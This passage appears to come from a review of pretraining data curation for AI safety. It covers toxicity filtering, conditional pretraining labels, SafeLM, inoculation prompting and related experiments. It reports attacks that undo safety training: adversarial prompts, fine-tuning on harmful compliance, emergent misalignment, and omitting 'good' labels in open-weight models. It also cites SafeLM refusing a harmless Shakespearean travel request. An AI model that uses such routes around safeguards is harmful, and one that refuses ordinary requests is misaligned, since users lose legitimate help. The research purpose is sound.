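Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on comments labelled as non-toxic, rather than filtering pretraining data, and separately tried three ways of controlling its output. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. One method, which adjusts the model's activations as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned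 English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from 3 to almost 400.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Real abuse also tends to target minorities, so words such as "Muslim" are common in toxic comments, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A filter built on such a classifier then deletes harmless text, such as a mosque's newsletter, along with the insults. Some users may have to change how they write before a model understands them. The researchers also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

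However, users who write in African-American English may also gain from filtering. In DeepMind's tests, annotators' average toxicity ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for replies to tweets in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for replies to tweets in white-aligned English. With 100 samples for each model and dialect, the difference between the dialects could be chance, but contrary to the automatic scores, annotators did not find the filtered model more abusive towards one group.

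Comparing losses can also miss serious bias. Suppose an output filter accepts every text about men but only one in a hundred about women. Texts about women would almost disappear from the output, yet the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05 nats per token, because the filter's penalty on the whole text is spread over its tokens. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this bound and warn that a small gap in loss does not mean a model is fair.

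*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on stereotypes, using a small research corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing all of these sentences significantly reduced the trained model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less, so removing toxicity itself must account for much of the improvement. A filter can therefore reduce a model's prejudice about a group while making the model worse at predicting what members of that group write.

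Rewriting the toxic sentences with a larger model barely reduced bias in the same experiment, possibly because the larger model introduced biases of its own. Rewriting may work better for reducing toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method of rewriting toxic passages that keeps most of their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten corpus were much less toxic and performed about as well on other tasks, although their writing was slightly worse.

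### Filtered models recognise abuse less well

A model that moderates a website's comments must be able to recognise abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both how much abuse models with 1.5 billion parameters produced and how well they recognised it. They filtered a version of C4 that still contained obscene words, again using Perspective API. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

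The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing how well it recognised toxic text. The recognition scores below are the probability, as a percentage, that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. Social Bias Frames contains offensive and harmless statements, and DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers.

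| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output, harmless opening | Toxic output, toxic opening | Recognition, Social Bias Frames | Recognition, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 93.2 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 89.8 | 81.9 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 89.4 | 75.6 |

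Stricter filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Recognition fell only slightly on Social Bias Frames, and on DynaHate it fell seriously only with the strictest filter. That filter also removed 39% of the training data, which may explain part of the drop. But the inverse filter improved recognition even though it also removed data, so the toxic text itself seems to have helped. Fine-tuning on labelled examples evidently did not make up for removing that text.

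The same filters worked less well on the Pile, a more varied corpus that includes books, scientific papers and code. The strictest one removed 40% of the documents, but the share of toxic openings that produced at least one toxic continuation fell only from 88.9% to 78.5%.

Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering for quality can make a model more toxic. When they removed about a quarter of C4 with a common quality filter, which keeps web pages that resemble Wikipedia and books, their combined measure of toxic output rose by 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since they contain polished writing but also more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources. But the inverse quality filter also raised toxicity, so the researchers could not fully explain the effect. Developers usually remove far more text for quality than for safety, so they should check whether quality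 filtering makes their models more toxic.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should give priority to recognition during pretraining and use later methods to reduce toxic output.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Harvard took this further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to a clean corpus. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the clean corpus, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models at each step. The amount of C4 was fixed, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the clean text in the training data.

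The argument for including more toxic examples in the training data assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then damages them too. More toxic examples should make the direction for toxicity more distinct, so a developer could suppress it with less damage.

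They first tested this on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns with only four dimensions. They measured a pattern's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other pattern's, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. When one pattern was rare, it was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as they added examples of it.

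In the language models, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to detect toxic statements from the activations of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If toxicity has a clear direction in these activations, the classifiers should be accurate. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained with none, a small but statistically reliable difference. They put more weight on a group of heads that became especially accurate, because steering uses only the most accurate heads.

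Steering shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities. Perspective API rated the output from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean less toxic output. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering harmed the model.

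| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

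Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With steering of the same strength, it was less toxic, but that steering did not damage the two models equally. When both had a loss of about 2.85, they scored almost the same on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 and 13.3), although the toxic-data model was still clearly less toxic on ToxiGen. With weak steering, which did little damage, it was less toxic on both tests. Of the shares of 4chan data tested, 10% worked best, and above that the steered models became more toxic again.

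The preference training results are more convincing because they involve a standard post-training method and hardly any extra damage to the model. After the same preference training, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0 (lower scores mean less toxic output). Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73, respectively. With supervised fine-tuning, the model with toxic data had an advantage of only about two points.

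Li and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial prompts. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the toxic-data model. They used 200 prompts, so the gap is 15 prompts and could be due to chance. The steered toxic-data model was also considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, which may have made it less able to comply with any request.

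A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares C4, an unusually clean corpus, with one that contains at least 5% 4chan. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic by Perspective API's measure, compared with 0.6% of those in C4. The results are therefore an argument against removing every trace of abuse, but they do not show that a developer with an ordinary web corpus should add more.

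Developers can already steer ordinary models without preparing them in this way. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a newer steering method reduced toxic output from 8.42% to 0.06% in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and from 5.92% to 0.58% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to 21.1 in the Llama model and from 17.2 to 19.5 in the Qwen model. We can't tell whether toxic pretraining data made this easier without matching models trained on more or less toxic text.

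Other results from 2025 and 2026 fit this idea. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems worked better than only removing stories about bad ones, and many of the added stories show the AI rejecting a bad option. This suggests that a model may benefit from seeing bad behaviour next to a better response, a pairing that 4chan rarely provides.

Adding toxic text to the training data has a drawback for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the steering, and it is then more abusive than a model trained on clean data.

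### Explicit pictures and missing women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how filtering the training data affected an image generator in 2022. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures among hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set them to catch nearly all such pictures, reasoning that it would be much easier to train the model on more data later than to remove something it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

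OpenAI tested the filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material, even when a prompt asked for it. But it also drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew some women.

A simple check of the captions showed that the filters had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected two causes: the original dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

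The company tried to undo the shift by weighting the remaining pictures differently. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats. Doubling the training penalty on every dog picture restores the balance.

To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each. The weight of each picture was

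P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gave an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset, the picture's weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. By Bayes' rule, this ratio estimates how frequent such pictures were before filtering, divided by how frequent they were afterwards. In the example, dogs fell from a half to a third of the data and get a weight of 1.5, while cats rose from a half to two thirds and get 0.75, so the ratio of the weights is again two to one.

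The method works only because the classifier is imprecise. For every picture that survives the filter, the exact ratio is p(C), the share of the data that the filter keeps, so a perfect classifier would weight all surviving pictures equally and change nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a simple linear classifier on top of a small image-recognition network. It could detect broad categories that the filter had thinned out, but could not reproduce the filter's decision on each picture.

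After weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were each within 1% of their original values, one above and one below. OpenAI gives no figures for the generated images, but reports that a filtered model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

The weights can restore only the balance of the original data, which already showed more male chief executives than female ones. OpenAI later addressed that bias at run time, with a technique applied when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

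For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* states that this left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Where a developer can build one, a more precise filter is a better remedy than reweighting the filtered data, because reweighting cannot restore the removed images.

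### Why biology and abuse may differ

Filtering worked much better against weapons-related biology than against toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove its source. Propensities such as abuse or a willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge. A model that has learned ordinary English and read about angry or cruel people already has most of what it needs to write an insult. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that bad examples help a model avoid bad behaviour only when the behaviour is a propensity.

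The amounts of text removed are consistent with this. The strong biology filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and reduced the model to chance on the test with hidden options. DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter removed 78%, but the model could still produce toxic text when given toxic openings. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the toxicity filter clearly achieved less despite removing much more text.

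O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, whereas the models trained without biology data did. However, the two groups of models also differ in size and training, and only Maini's had been through post-training, so what was filtered out is not the only possible explanation.

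Rathi and Radford suggest why the two cases might also differ in later training. After token filtering, a model can easily refuse medical questions because they contain unfamiliar words. But most words in toxic text also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to judge how they are used, which is harder without examples. This may be why adding toxic text helped in Li and colleagues' experiments.

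But filters do change how models tend to behave. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter more than halved how often harmless openings led to toxic output, and removing toxic sentences reduced a model's social bias. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on harmful advice can start to behave badly in general. The researchers scored how much each training example contributed to this effect, and could substantially strengthen or weaken it by filtering on that score.

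The hypothesis is therefore too strong if it means that filtering cannot affect propensities at all. It is more plausible for provoked behaviour and fine-tuning attacks. Even then, how widely the material needed for a behaviour is spread through the corpus may matter more than whether the behaviour counts as knowledge or propensity. Drawing explicit pictures well takes visual detail that comes largely from explicit pictures. This could be why OpenAI's filter had an effect even on direct requests, although a ban on such pictures seems to be a rule about propensity. Conversely, a filter may not be able to remove a fact that a model can work out from general chemistry, even though that fact is knowledge.

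To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether toxic text was filtered from their training data, give both the same post-training, and then fine-tune them on increasing amounts of abuse. The hypothesis would be weakened if the filtered model needed many times more abuse to become as toxic as the other, just as models filtered for virology need many times more virology papers to catch up with unfiltered ones. It would also be weakened if a model became harder to misuse for weapons-related biology because it had studied the subject before safety training. The claim about knowledge would be undermined if a large model could reconstruct a filtered science from related fields, although filtering has so far become more effective as models have grown.

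## Labelling unwanted text instead of removing it

Filtering out abusive text also removes the harmless material around it and makes the model worse at recognising abuse. Conditional pretraining avoids both problems by keeping the unwanted text and labelling it. The model learns to write both wanted and unwanted text, and the developer then uses the labels to request only the wanted kind.

### From score to label to request

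Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a simple version with four steps:

1. A program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code. An automatic scorer rates every segment.
2. The developer puts a "good" marker in front of each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. Both markers are new tokens with no other use.
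3. The model trains on the marked text in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token.
4. When the finished model runs, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker and sets the probability of the "bad" marker to zero.

Earlier models had used similar labels. CTRL, from 2019, put a code for the source or style in front of whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking segments worked substantially better. Google's PaLM 2 later used control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data, and still produced less toxic text when prompted to.

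Suppose a ten-sentence forum thread is about repairing a bicycle brake, but the fourth sentence is an insult. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the insult or throw away nine useful sentences. With labels, the model learns about brakes from the entire thread. The training data also keeps an example that a document filter would have removed, in which a calm sentence marked "good" directly follows an insult marked "bad".

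When the labels apply to whole documents, this advantage disappears in theory. In the made-up corpus from the filtering example, 20,000 documents have a hostile opening, and 18,000 of those are toxic. A classifier that catches 95% of toxic documents would mark 17,100 of the 20,000 as "bad". Of the 2,900 marked "good", 900 are toxic. A perfectly trained model asked for "good" text would therefore continue a hostile opening with toxic text 31% of the time, the same rate as after filtering.

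Real models are not perfectly trained, however, and they can learn grammar, facts and reasoning from text that the developer doesn't want them to imitate. They also learn what such text looks like, and Li and colleagues' experiments with 4chan text suggest that this can make it easier to stop models from producing it.

### Whoever supplies the label controls the behaviour

Conditional pretraining changes only the training data, but the developer still has to ask for "good" text every time the model runs. If nobody supplies a label, the model has to infer one from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this as

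P(next token | context) = the sum over labels of P(next token | context, label) × P(label | context).

Whoever writes the context determines the last factor. In the made-up corpus, a hostile opening makes the "bad" label 85.5% likely, so without a label in the context, the model continues with toxic text 90% of the time, the same rate as if the developer had not labelled the data. A label in the context replaces this estimate, so "good" lowers the rate to 31% and "bad" raises it to 100%.

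A filtered model would have the same 31% rate no matter who ran it. A company that hosts a labelled model can get the lower rate by inserting the "good" marker itself and deleting any markers that users type. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the marker out or ask for "bad" text. Conditional pretraining therefore relies on both data curation and a small amount of inference-time control to meet a requirement, and with an open-weight model the user has that control.

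### Labels compared with filters and weights

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, and set three requirements:

- **No toxic text.** A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic.
- **No personal data.** A detector counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names.
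- **Tidy Python code.** A program counted violations of the language's official style guide.

They judged general ability mainly by how closely each model's predictions matched the output of a much larger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code.

| Method | What happens to badly scored text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | It stays, with a "bad" marker | Among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
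| Filtering | The whole document goes if its average score is poor | Little unwanted text, but the largest loss of ability on personal data and code style |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes its tokens less probable | A large improvement on toxicity, a slight one on the others |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less | A slight improvement, with some loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below what the model predicted | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

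The ordinary model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training reduced the score to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the ordinary model's. Filtering did better than conditional training only on code style.

Reward-weighted regression may have performed poorly in the toxicity experiment because its weights differed too little between toxic and harmless sentences. The poor result would otherwise be surprising, because the weights have the same form, exp(r/β), as the target of penalised reinforcement learning. The reward r ran from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for certainly harmless, and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence still had exp(−1), or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. Such weights could cut the odds of toxicity by a factor of at most 2.7.

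Conditional training did little harm to other abilities, except in programming. Models trained this way were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage. Of the methods tested, conditional training also came closest to ordinary training on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. But all the methods lowered the share of programming problems solved, and only filtering closed the gap with ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

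Korbak and colleagues also tested the models with prompts that another model had written to provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the models trained on labelled text still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity by a wide margin, but the least robust on personal data. Scores for every method worsened each round, with no sign of levelling off, so a "good" marker at the start evidently does not stop a hostile prompt from influencing what follows.

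### The same feedback after pretraining

To test whether labels are needed from the start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the rest. All models trained on about the same total amount of text. None of the models that started using the scores late matched the one trained with labels throughout.

On the personal data task, the fully labelled model produced about one detected item per 770 characters (0.0013 per character). A model given feedback during the second half of training produced one per 560, and a model given feedback during the last tenth produced one per 430. Most of these items were probably harmless, because the detector also counts the names of places and organisations. The difference was larger under adversarial testing, where the fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that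 a model with late labels had after one.

Even the last tenth of training is more than instruction tuning typically used at the time, which was less than 2% as much text as pretraining. But two limitations weaken this evidence against post-training. The late feedback was all supervised training. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which today's developers depend on, but left it out because they could not get competitive results from it. The models were also tiny by current standards.

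### SafeLM: rewriting, refusals and a warning tag

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with several other kinds of curation to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 600 billion tokens. The researchers first rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher rating to miss as little harmful text as possible. That rating determined how they treated each page.

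Another language model rewrote each page rated 1 to 3 in one of 12 styles, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and included an explanation of why the subject is sensitive. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. The team then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the reasons would also appear outside conversations.

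Finally, they inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. Tagging 3% or 10% of positions worked less well.

To measure the effect of each addition, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

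| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |
| The full method, with tags guiding the output | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe material, and so never having learned how to respond to it. They say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but the rewritten pages and the refusals each helped more, whether the final rate is the 20.0% in their text or the 23.0% in their chart.

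The base models completed harmful text in 44.1% of cases with standard pretraining and 28.8% with SafeLM's. Post-training then made all the models look safe, with the standard model complying with 1.6% of harmful requests and SafeLM with 0.7%. The difference from pretraining reappeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning had weakened the refusals.

### How the tag steers the output

Unlike a "good" marker, SafeLM's tag doesn't have to be put in the prompt, because the model predicts it. Since the tag fills about 5% of positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, a well-trained model should give it a probability of about 0.05 times the chance that the current text is unsafe. A probability of 0.04 would then mean that the text is 80% likely to be unsafe. Training with the tag therefore gives the model a built-in classifier of the kind that guided decoding otherwise needs as a separate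 program.

Maini and colleagues use this in a procedure they call Safe Beam Search. The program keeps several partial replies at once and extends each with a number of possible tokens. It discards the half of the extended replies that the warning tag is most likely to follow. From the rest, it keeps the replies with the highest overall probability under the model, then repeats the process.

The rule is relative because the program always discards half of the candidates. It therefore discards some even when all are harmless, and keeps the least suspicious ones even when all are harmful. An absolute limit on the tag's probability would be easier to interpret, but would sometimes leave the program with no candidates.

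The tags had to be in the pretraining data to work well. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the full method. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of tagging the pretraining data alone, because the full method also included some tagged examples in instruction tuning to maintain the association.

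Most of SafeLM's final improvement, from 23.0% to 8.3%, depends on running the search. Someone who downloads the weights and generates text in the usual way gets the 23.0% model. The rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons work without the search, so only their benefit comes from data alone.

Researchers disagree about whether SafeLM also refuses too much. Maini and colleagues tested it on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found it at least as helpful as the standard model. But *Safety Pretraining* acknowledges a modest drawback from excessive refusals elsewhere. *Beyond Safe Data*, which proposes a rival method, gives examples of such refusals. In one, SafeLM declined to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate.

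### A retest with deliberate attacks

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues put two SafeLM models through a harsher test, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned the models on examples of harmful compliance rather than school mathematics, and also attacked them in several other ways. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new harmful requests, based on whether the model tried to comply and whether the answer was useful.

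On average, filtering helped only slightly against fine-tuning, and it made the models substantially more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

These results are compatible with Maini and colleagues' because the two teams measured different things. Training on mathematics weakens the refusals without teaching a replacement, so the model probably reverts to behaviour learned in pretraining, and it helps if that behaviour is better. Training on examples of complying with harmful requests teaches the bad behaviour directly, and a model that writes fluent English needs few examples to learn it. SafeLM's data may therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone who wants a harmful model.

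The retest also did not evaluate SafeLM as a whole, because it compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one and did not examine the warning tag or Safe Beam Search. The two teams agree on filtering, since Maini and colleagues' filtered model did worse than the one trained on everything.

### When the labelled text should arrive

*Safety Pretraining* used the altered data from the first step. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study from largely the same team, tested introducing such data later. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then switched to the full mix of rewritten pages, refusals and tags.

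The best starting point depended on how the model would generate text. With Safe Beam Search, base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the tags were present from the start of training, probably because the search relies on a strong association between the tag and unsafe text, which takes time to learn. A simple classifier could also separate safe from unsafe text most cleanly using these models' activations. With ordinary generation, base models were safest with a starting point 20% or 60% of the way through training. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe, as in the earlier result on filtering.

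The case for tagging early is weaker when models face deliberate attacks. Against prompts optimised to break each model, Safe Beam Search worked significantly better when tagging began 20% or 60% of the way through training than when it began at the start. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked.

Starting early did not harm general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had the full mix from the beginning scored highest. Starting earlier also means more rewritten and refusal data in total, so the experiment does not isolate timing. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not simply rise with the amount of this data, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

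### Web addresses as labels, removed at the end

If a model could learn from labels and then work without them, the developer would not have to supply one at inference. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using labels that took no work to create. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain documents for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown.

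The cooldown is necessary if the model will be used without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when tested without labels, compared with 55.7% for a standard model. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7% after 160 billion training tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion to reach the same score.

Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same average, so the labels seem to help mainly by showing which documents belong together. Removing them still hurts performance in some cases. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden type from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they caught up and did better on the tasks that followed.

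A prohibition such as "no abusive language" still needs the label after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues cut toxicity several-fold relative to a standard model by starting the text with en.wikipedia.org. The choice of address also affected results on a test of common sense, where the same model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with that of 4chan.

The theory predicts this, because the cooldown text is an ordinary sample of the corpus, and a model that fits it perfectly will write insults as often as they appear in the corpus. A developer could use only harmless text for the cooldown, but that would be filtering the last part of training, and it would have filtering's usual weakness against hostile prompts.

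### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also label only the unwanted text. If every bad example has the label and no good example does, the unlabelled text is what filtering would have left, and a perfectly trained model will behave well when the label is absent. Inoculation prompting applies this idea to fine-tuning, so it belongs to post-training even though it changes only the training text.

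*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of labelling with GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. The researchers began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out after training. The model then answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

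They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour more generally. The three training sets contained insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced general bad behaviour when the models were then used without that instruction. The models still learned the narrow habit in each set, including writing insecure code, so a developer who objects to the habit itself needs an instruction that describes it.

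Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. When the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, the model needs little adjustment to predict one, so training does less to make it answer in Spanish in general. Consistent with this, the method worked only when the instruction described the unwanted trait. A similarly worded instruction that mentioned code but not its errors had no effect.

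The instruction must therefore already mean something to the model before training, whereas the markers in conditional pretraining acquire their meaning during training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions worked better the more strongly they brought out the bad behaviour before training. This makes the method harder to use on models that already refuse to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out either bad advice or general misalignment, perhaps because the original model rejected them.

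Tan and colleagues also found that they could bring the unwanted behaviour back fairly easily with other instructions, including one that was about writing code and did not mention malice. Even without such an instruction, the inoculated models very occasionally gave misaligned answers.

If developers label unwanted text in training and leave the label out in everyday use, the model can behave well without being told to. This does not give the lasting protection that filtering out knowledge of viruses gives. The model has still learned the unwanted behaviour and a suitable prompt can bring it out, so developers cannot rely on leaving out the label when other people write the prompts.

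### A label that users cannot overwrite

Castillo and colleagues keep the label and try to prevent users from changing it. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate component that processes labels and passes the results to the component that writes text. Information flows only in that direction, so nothing in a prompt can change the labels.

The labels also carry much more detail than "good" and "bad". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find recognisable features in an existing model, then grouped them into 844 topics and styles. They labelled each stretch of training text with some of the topics and styles it contained and some it didn't. To make the model being trained depend on these labels, they spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next.

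Steering had a stronger effect on Mancelle-3B than on a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, and adversarial prompts were much less able to undo it. The steering was about as strong as with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much more robust, although Mancelle-3B had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe, which suggests that the separate channel itself makes a difference.

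The design changes the network as well as the data, so it goes beyond curation. It also needs someone to set the labels. When nobody does, Mancelle-3B predicts them from the preceding text, so the writer of the prompt regains some influence. A company that hosts the model can keep the labels it cares about fixed, but anyone who runs their own copy can set them however they like.

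## Behaviour that remains when every bad example is gone

Filters and labels depend on finding the texts that show the unwanted behaviour. But a model can acquire behaviour that no text in its training data shows. It can infer a harmful answer from facts that are individually harmless, or pick up a trait from another model by training on its output.

### Harmful answers inferred from harmless facts

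*Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates the first possibility with MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health outcomes, some marked unsafe. The researchers linked drugs to outcomes at random, so a model can learn the links only from its training text.

In this world, whether a model may link a drug to a harmful outcome depends on the direction of the statement. The model may say "Drug B leads to heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects. It may not say "Heart failure can be caused by drug B", because that answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. For safe outcomes, the model may use both directions.

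The researchers used templates to turn the links into text and trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of it. They then fine-tuned the models to answer permitted questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused harmful questions asked directly, so the researchers also tested them under an attack at inference time and after further fine-tuning on harmless examples. An answer counted as harmful only if it named a drug that really caused the outcome.

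One model trained on all four kinds of statement, as a baseline. The table shows how often the other four gave harmful answers.

| Pretraining data | Under attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every statement about an unsafe outcome removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Forbidden statements removed, safety judgements inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

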